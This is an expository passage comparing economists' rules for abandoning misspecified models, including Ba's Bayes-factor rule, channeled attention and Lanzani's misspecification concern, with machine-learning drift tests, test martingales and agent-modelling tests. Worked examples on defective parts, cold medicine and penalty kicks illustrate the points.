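Ba proved that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the correct model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent can get stuck. In such an equilibrium, the actions that look best under the model produce exactly the results the model predicts, and there is some chance that the agent eventually stops trying other actions. The result depends on the agent never experimenting to compare models. A pessimist who put a few dollars into the risky asset would have as much evidence as the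 optimist after 13 periods.

Overconfidence can persist in a similar way. Suppose a team's output is (effort + own ability) × colleague's ability, and the true abilities are 1 for the worker and 3 for the colleague. A worker who believes their own ability is 2 and makes an effort of 3 sees an output of 12 and concludes that the colleague's ability is 12/5 = 2.4. Effort then seems less worthwhile. If the worker cuts it to 1, output is 6 and the estimate falls to 2, which seems to justify the cut.

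If a worker puts their own ability at 0, the same cut in effort would raise their estimate of the colleague from 4 to 6, which makes effort look worthwhile again. Such a worker may keep changing effort, and no single estimate explains the output at both effort levels. Ba concludes that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence.

The rule can also make an agent drop a true model if it considers too many rivals. Suppose α is 10 and the agent correctly believes that a 12-sided die is fair. If there are 12 rivals, each almost certain of a different number, the first roll will give one of them a Bayes factor of nearly 12. The agent will switch, and may never return if its next actions produce no data that distinguish the models. When the agent's model is true, the expected value of each rival's Bayes factor after the next observation equals its current value, so by Ville's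 inequality each rival has at most a 1/α chance of ever reaching α. The chance that any of K rivals does so is at most K/α, which is below 1 when α is greater than K. Ba shows that the problem goes away in that case.

Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the paper, adds that a simple wrong model can be more robust than a complex correct one. A correct model with 100 equally weighted settings might give the data only about a hundredth of the probability that its best setting does. A simple wrong model that has no settings to estimate and predicts the data as well as that best setting would then give the data about 100 times the probability that the correct model does.

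### Evidence that nobody counts

An agent can keep a wrong model even when contrary data appear. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) describes an agent that sees the results of every option, including the ones it didn't choose, and can look up past records. But it attends only to data that are relevant to its decisions under its current model. It drops that model when the data it has noticed are far more likely under a convincing alternative. Formally, the ratio of the two probabilities must grow without limit as the data accumulate.

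An agent therefore needs more than an improbable observation to drop its model. Every exact sequence of 1,000 coin flips is extremely improbable if the coin is fair, but 1,000 heads in a row also suggest an obvious alternative, that the coin is biased. Requiring such an alternative avoids Weinstein's objection to a threshold on the probability of each piece of news.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a patient who often takes a useless cold medicine. Suppose 80% of colds clear up within a week, with or without the medicine. The patient is certain that only 30% of untreated colds do, but is unsure about treated ones, and so sees a reason to count only the treated colds. Since 80% of those clear up in time, the medicine appears to work very well. The patient never counts the untreated colds, which could reveal the mistake. If 16 of 20 untreated colds cleared up within a week,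 that result would be over 40,000 times as likely under the true rate as under the patient's.

They call such an error attentionally stable. A patient who was unsure about both rates would have counted both kinds of cold and discovered the truth, so knowing less at the start can help. People discover other errors by accident. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice that they are still buying it, when a real cure would have ended the need. By contrast, a person's use of cold medicine never looks surprising, because colds always end.

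People tend to keep a model that leaves out something relevant. If a model makes needless distinctions, those distinctions usually lead people to collect the data that show they are needless. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian seaweed farmers who ignored the size of their pods, although their own experience could have taught them that it mattered. The researchers also argue that delegating questions to other people or to algorithms can keep someone from discovering that the questions are wrong.

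They admit that real people notice some things they weren't looking for. The error also lasts only because the agent gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. If the agent gave it even a tiny probability, the neglected data would be worth tracking, and the agent would learn in the long run. They reply that attention takes effort in real life, so a person may still ignore an unlikely possibility.

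### Doubt without a switch

An agent could also become more cautious when its models fit badly, without replacing them. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that has a set of models but worries that none is true, and worries less when they explain past data well. It values an action with payoff u at

average over models q of { minimum over p of [average of u under p + (1/λ) × KL(p ‖ q)] }.

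For each model q, the agent imagines that the true probabilities are some other distribution p, chosen to make the action look bad. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), penalizes choices of p that are far from q. A larger λ shrinks this penalty, so it represents greater concern that the model is wrong.

Suppose an agent has one model, in which a risky action pays $100 with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing. A safe action pays $80. If the agent has no concern that its model is wrong (λ = 0), it values the risky action at $90. That value falls to about $84 when λ is 0.01 and $75 when λ is 0.02. At $75, the agent prefers the safe action, even though its model still gives the risky action a 90% chance of paying $100.

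An agent's long-run behaviour depends on how harshly it judges its models. Lanzani shows that a lenient agent, which blames too many bad predictions on chance, ends up trusting the closest model completely, if its behaviour settles. An overly demanding agent ends up preparing for the worst case. An agent that judges the fit with a proper likelihood-ratio test stays moderately concerned that its models are wrong, but its behaviour may never settle.

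Lanzani uses this to offer another explanation for cycles in monetary policy. While a central bank follows a cautious policy, its models predict the results well, and it worries less that the models are wrong. It then tries a more aggressive policy, whose results the models predict badly, so it becomes more worried again and returns to the cautious policy.

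## The machine tests and the economists' rules compared

A factory's model predicts that each part has a 5% chance of being defective, independently of the others. An inspector opens 40 parts and finds eight defective, while the model predicts about two. Whether the factory should drop the model depends on which test it uses.

### Forty parts and eight defects

If the model is true, the chance of eight or more defects is about 0.0007. This p-value is small enough to reject the model by any usual standard, and the factory can calculate it without another model.

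The same result is much less probable when described as an exact sequence of good and defective parts. That sequence has a probability of 0.05⁸ × 0.95³², or about 8 in a trillion, but nearly every exact sequence is improbable. Even a particular sequence with two defects, the number the model predicts, has a probability of only 0.04%. An agent that applied a 5% threshold to whole sequences would keep the model only if it found no defects, so it would drop a true model 87% of the time. Weinstein's warning about the ten coin flips applies here too, so someone must decide what counts as the news before applying a rule like Ortoleva's.

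Ba's rule compares the model with a rival. Against a rival that predicts 20% defects, each defective part multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each good part multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Eight defective parts and 32 good ones bring it to about 268, which is strong evidence for the rival. The Bayes factor is the same whether the agent records the exact sequence or only the number of defects, because the number of sequences with eight defects, 77 million, cancels out of the ratio.

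If the only rival predicts 1% defects, the Bayes factor is about 0.00001, and the agent keeps the 5% model. A Bayesian who initially thought the two models equally likely would now be 99.999% sure of the 5% model. Ba acknowledges that an agent may keep a model under which the data are very improbable if they are improbable under the rival too.

A detector that uses only photographs of the parts might find nothing wrong. If the defects are cracks inside the casing, the photographs look the same as before, so no score computed from them can reveal the change. The same detector might raise an alarm over a new casing colour that doesn't affect quality.

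The eight defects are also weak evidence that the change is harmful. Suppose the factory can live with a defect rate of up to 10%. That rate would produce eight or more defects in 40 parts with a probability of about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than 0.0007. A monitor that checks after every part would need stronger evidence still.

### A Bayes factor is a bet

Ba's Bayes factor and the gambler's wealth in a stream monitor are the same kind of quantity. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, set out the connection. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an observation under the current model and p₁(x) its probability under the rival. Each observation multiplies the Bayes factor by p₁(x)/p₀(x). If the current model is true, the average multiplier is

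Σ p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1.

For the factory, this is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1. The Bayes factor starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow while the current model is true, so it is a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, an agent that switches when the Bayes factor reaches c has at most a 1/c chance of ever leaving a true model, however long it keeps checking.

With c = 100, the chance of wrongly leaving the 5% model for the 20% one is at most 1%. If every fifth part is defective, the agent switches at the 35th part, when the Bayes factor jumps from 33 to 133. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that because of such jumps, the bound can exceed the true chance, since it is exact only if the Bayes factor never overshoots the threshold. Here the Bayes factor can land anywhere between 100 and 400 when the agent switches,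 so the true chance lies between 0.25% and 1%.

The order of the parts matters too. If all eight defective parts come first, the Bayes factor climbs to 65,536 and then falls back to 268 as the good parts follow. Shafer and colleagues warn that the highest value so far exaggerates the evidence. The inverse of that highest value is still a valid p-value, even for someone who checks the Bayes factor after every part. When every fifth part is defective, that p-value is 1/268, or 0.0037, about five times the 0.0007 that the inspector gets by deciding in advance to check once, after 40 parts.

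The connection also works in reverse. Shafer and colleagues show how to construct a rival theory from a test martingale. A stream monitor that bets on low p-values multiplies its wealth by 1.5 − p, which is the Bayes factor for a rival theory in which the p-values have density 1.5 − p instead of being spread evenly. The monitor therefore has a rival, but that rival only predicts how unusual the scores will be, so the monitor can win its bet without giving the operator a better way to predict defects.

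The 1/c guarantee requires a current model with no free parameters. Suppose the factory's model instead assigns equal probability to defect rates of 1% and 5%. Its probability of a defect in the first part is then 3%, so the 20% rival's Bayes factor after one part is 6.67 if the part is defective and 0.825 if it is good. If the true rate is 5%, the average Bayes factor is 0.05 × 6.67 + 0.95 × 0.825 = 1.12, an expected rise of 12% on the first part, even though the current model includes the true rate.

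*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that models with several possible settings need a more general tool, the e-process. One way to build an e-process is to divide the rival's probability by that of the best-fitting setting instead of the average over settings. This makes the ratio smaller, so it can't exceed the test martingale for the true setting.

An agent that keeps using the average is still partly protected from wrongly leaving the model. If the true setting has a prior weight of w, the average is at least w times the probability under that setting, so the chance of ever wrongly leaving is at most 1/(wc). For the factory, this bound is 2%. The bound is useless if w is 1/c or less. Ba derives a similar condition for wrong models. A model can persist against every possible rival only if the agent initially gives a probability of at least 1/c to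 the settings that support a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent can get stuck.

None of these limits covers the opposite mistake of keeping a false model. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) considers tests that also accept the original hypothesis when the Bayes factor falls low enough. The limit on wrong acceptances holds only on average over the effects that the rival hypothesis allows. If the rival is "some rate above 5%" and the true rate is 6%, the factory may wrongly accept 5% more often than the stated limit.

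### Where the rules differ

The table compares the rules in their standard form. Each entry follows from how the researchers define their rule, but the comparison between machine tests and economic theories is an inference, not a result from any of the papers.

| Rule | Needs a rival? | Evidence | Looks at | Measures | Do actions shape the data? | Supplies a replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
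| Score for a single input | Usually not | One input | Inputs | Unfamiliarity | No | No |
| Conformal test martingale | Only a rival pattern of p-values | Accumulated | Inputs, or outcomes if labels arrive | Any change | No | No |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | No | Accumulated | Outcomes | A chosen loss | No | No |
| Ortoleva | Only to choose the next model | One piece of news | Any event | Fit | No | Yes |
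| Foster and Young | No | One test period | Opponent's actions | Fit | Yes | A random guess |
| Cho and Kasa | No | Running average | Outcomes | Fit | Yes | A random choice that favours accuracy |
| Ba | Yes | Accumulated | Outcomes | Fit | Yes | Yes |
| Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues | Yes | Accumulated | Outcomes that seem relevant | Fit | No | Yes |

A test that doesn't compare the model with an alternative can show an operator that something is wrong, even if the operator has no idea what. With enough data, though, it will reject any model that is even slightly wrong, which includes nearly all of them. A test against an alternative model avoids needless rejections but only works if someone has thought of a good alternative. It seems sensible to use tests without an alternative to decide when to be suspicious, and tests against one to decide which model to adopt.

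Someone who has already retrained a classifier could use Ba's rule to decide whether to install the new version. For each new case with a known label, the Bayes factor is multiplied by the new classifier's probability for that label divided by the old one's. If the old skin classifier gives a photograph a 17% chance of showing melanoma and the new one gives it 71%, a biopsy that finds melanoma multiplies the factor by 4.2, and one that finds none multiplies it by 0.35. The new classifier must make its prediction before it receives the label. The 1/c guarantee applies only if the old probabilities are exactly right, so in practice it can guide the choice of threshold but may not hold.

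A detector that tests each part separately would miss a change in the defect rate, because no single defect is unusual under a model in which one part in 20 is defective. But one part with a kind of corrosion nobody has seen before might justify an immediate alarm, and it would barely change a running total of defects.

**Inputs or outcomes.** In most of the economists' theories, the agent soon learns the outcome of each action. Operators of machine learning models may have to wait months for labels, which helps explain why so many detectors use only inputs. Prinster and colleagues illustrate what such detectors can miss with the example of a new microbe that makes sepsis especially severe in children. The patients' ages stay the same, so a martingale computed only from ages stays low, while one that also uses outcomes raises the alarm.

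**Error or payoff.** Suppose shipping a defective part costs a factory $10 and testing a part first costs 80 cents. Testing is then worthwhile only if the defect rate is above 8%. If the rate rises from 5% to 7%, a model that assumes 5% is wrong, but the factory's best decision is still not to test. A rule based on the model's fit will eventually react to the rise anyway. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor could use the cost of bad decisions as its loss, provided that cost has a known maximum.

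Some economists do judge models by payoff. Ba describes work by Fudenberg and Lanzani on populations in which models spread if they lead to better actions, and work by He and Libgober on games in which a wrong belief can benefit the person who holds it. Payoff and fit to the data can conflict. Ba finds that a model can persist against a rival that fits the data less well but would lead to better actions, as the trade-off model did in Cho and Kasa's simulation.

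**Actions that shape the data.** If the factory stops ordering from a supplier because its model predicts bad parts, the mix of parts changes. This can break the exchangeability that conformal tests assume. The Bayes factor's guarantee still holds, because its multiplier averages 1 under a true model whichever supplier the factory picks. But the factory stops learning about the supplier it dropped, so if its model is wrong only about that supplier, the Bayes factor may never change again.

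### What the model leaves out

Li and colleagues' network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The patient described by Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues never counted untreated colds. Both keep only the information their current task seems to need, and so discard the evidence of a mistake.

In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers who were counting passes in a film of a basketball game often failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite this experiment and argue that people miss "statistical gorillas" in the same way. For example, an inspector might see each of the eight defective parts without ever noticing that there were eight.

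The parallel between the network and the patient is an inference from the two papers. If it holds, networks trained on finer or more varied categories should keep more of the features that reveal something new, just as people with overly fine categories are more likely to discover their mistake than people with overly coarse ones. The good results of networks with broad pre-training fit this prediction, but those networks had usually also seen many more images.

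The parallel fails in other respects. The patient's model makes a prediction about untreated colds, and counting them would prove it wrong. A classifier predicts labels, not which photographs will arrive, so even a very strange photograph of a dog can't prove it wrong until someone supplies the true label.

The patient can also correct the mistake more easily than the network can. If there are past records to look up, a doctor's question might be enough to make the patient count the untreated colds. If the network's features are the same for dogs and cats, examining those features more closely won't help, and someone has to go back to the photographs with a different network. Organisations hire outside consultants partly because outsiders are unsure of things that insiders think they know, and so check them. But a second network trained on the same three categories would probably have the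 same blind spot as the first.

The Mahalanobis distance has the opposite problem to the patient's, because it uses so many features that the few useful ones can get lost.

Finally, people can discover a mistake while keeping track of something else. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a family bagel business that tracks its total profits. The family will probably notice if it has misjudged how many bagels it sells at the current price, because profits will differ from what it expected. It is less likely to notice that it has misjudged how many it would sell at another price, even if that mistake costs more. A classifier doesn't track anything like total profits, but its operator can, for example by recording the share of photographs labelled melanoma.

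### Agents that test their models of other agents

Some AI researchers have built tests like the economists' into software agents. A trading program or a robot that works with people often needs a model of what someone else will do next. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys such models and discusses Foster and Young's test alongside later AI methods.

Many of these agents consider several possible types of opponent and update the probability of each by Bayes' rule. They face the same problem as the learner who considered only two hypotheses about a coin. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that an agent's certainty about one type shows only that it has discarded the others it considered.

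Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a way to test a hypothesis about another agent's behavior without a rival hypothesis. In their example, the agent has three possible actions, and the hypothesis predicts different probabilities for them at each step. Over five steps, the hypothesis gave the agent's actions probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20%, 60% and 20%. The whole sequence had a probability of about 0.05%, but even the most likely sequence had only a 5% chance. As with the defective parts, the raw probability is a poor guide to whether the hypothesis is correct.

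They therefore use scores. One score divides the probability of each observed action by that of the most likely action at that step, then averages the results. In the example it comes to 0.47, while the hypothesis predicts 0.81 on average. The test works as follows:

1. Use the hypothesis to simulate a sequence of actions for the same situations.
2. Score the real sequence and the simulated one, and average the difference over the steps so far.
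3. Simulate many more sequences and compare each with the first simulated one in the same way. Fit a curve to these differences, using a bell curve that can lean to one side.
4. Divide the height of the curve at the real difference by its height at the peak. Reject the hypothesis if the result is below 1%.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy treat this ratio as an approximate p-value. For a normal distribution, the ratio falls to 1% about three standard deviations from the peak, where the usual two-sided p-value is 0.24%, so a single test falsely rejects less often than a 1% threshold suggests. But the agent repeats the test throughout the interaction, with no limit like Ville's on the total chance of a false rejection.

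The first experiments used agents that chose actions at random, with probabilities that changed at every step. Each of the 1,000 interactions lasted 10,000 steps, and the agent's hypothesis was correct in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the test was correct at nearly every step. Simulating 50 sequences was enough, even with 20 possible actions, and each step took less than 10 milliseconds.

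One score did badly on its own. It compared how often the other agent had used each action overall with the average prediction, much as Foster and Young's players do. Over time, the actual and predicted frequencies both became nearly uniform across the actions, so a wrong hypothesis looked right. Even when a test needs no rival hypothesis, someone has to choose what it measures, and a poor choice can hide the error.

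The test was less reliable with agents that reacted to each other. In 78 simple games, it usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of the agents followed decision trees, in which each branch depends on what the other player has done. If the testing agent never takes the actions that lead to a branch, it can't discover that its hypothesis is wrong there. Ba's pessimist, who never buys the risky asset, has essentially the same problem.

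When the testing agent chose its actions at random, it detected many more wrong hypotheses, especially about decision trees. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks could choose actions with almost the same probabilities. Mistaking one such network for the other would do little harm.

Random actions can have bad results, and Albrecht and Stone warn that probing another agent may also change its behaviour in unintended ways. They list safe and efficient exploration as an open problem.

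An agent that keeps rejecting its model can try another learning method or fall back on a minimax strategy, which does as well as possible in the worst case. Albrecht and Stone also describe compromises between trusting a model and ignoring it. In one, the agent considers every model within a distance δ of the opponent's observed behaviour and prepares for the worst of them. This agent resembles Lanzani's, which considers unfavourable alternatives close to its model, although that comparison is again an inference.

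The goalkeeper facing penalties can use this method. Suppose 65 of the striker's last 100 shots went left. If δ is 10 percentage points, the true rate could be from 55% to 75%, so the goalkeeper should always dive left. If δ is 20 points, the rate could be as low as 45%, and the safest plan is to dive each way half the time, the same as with no data.
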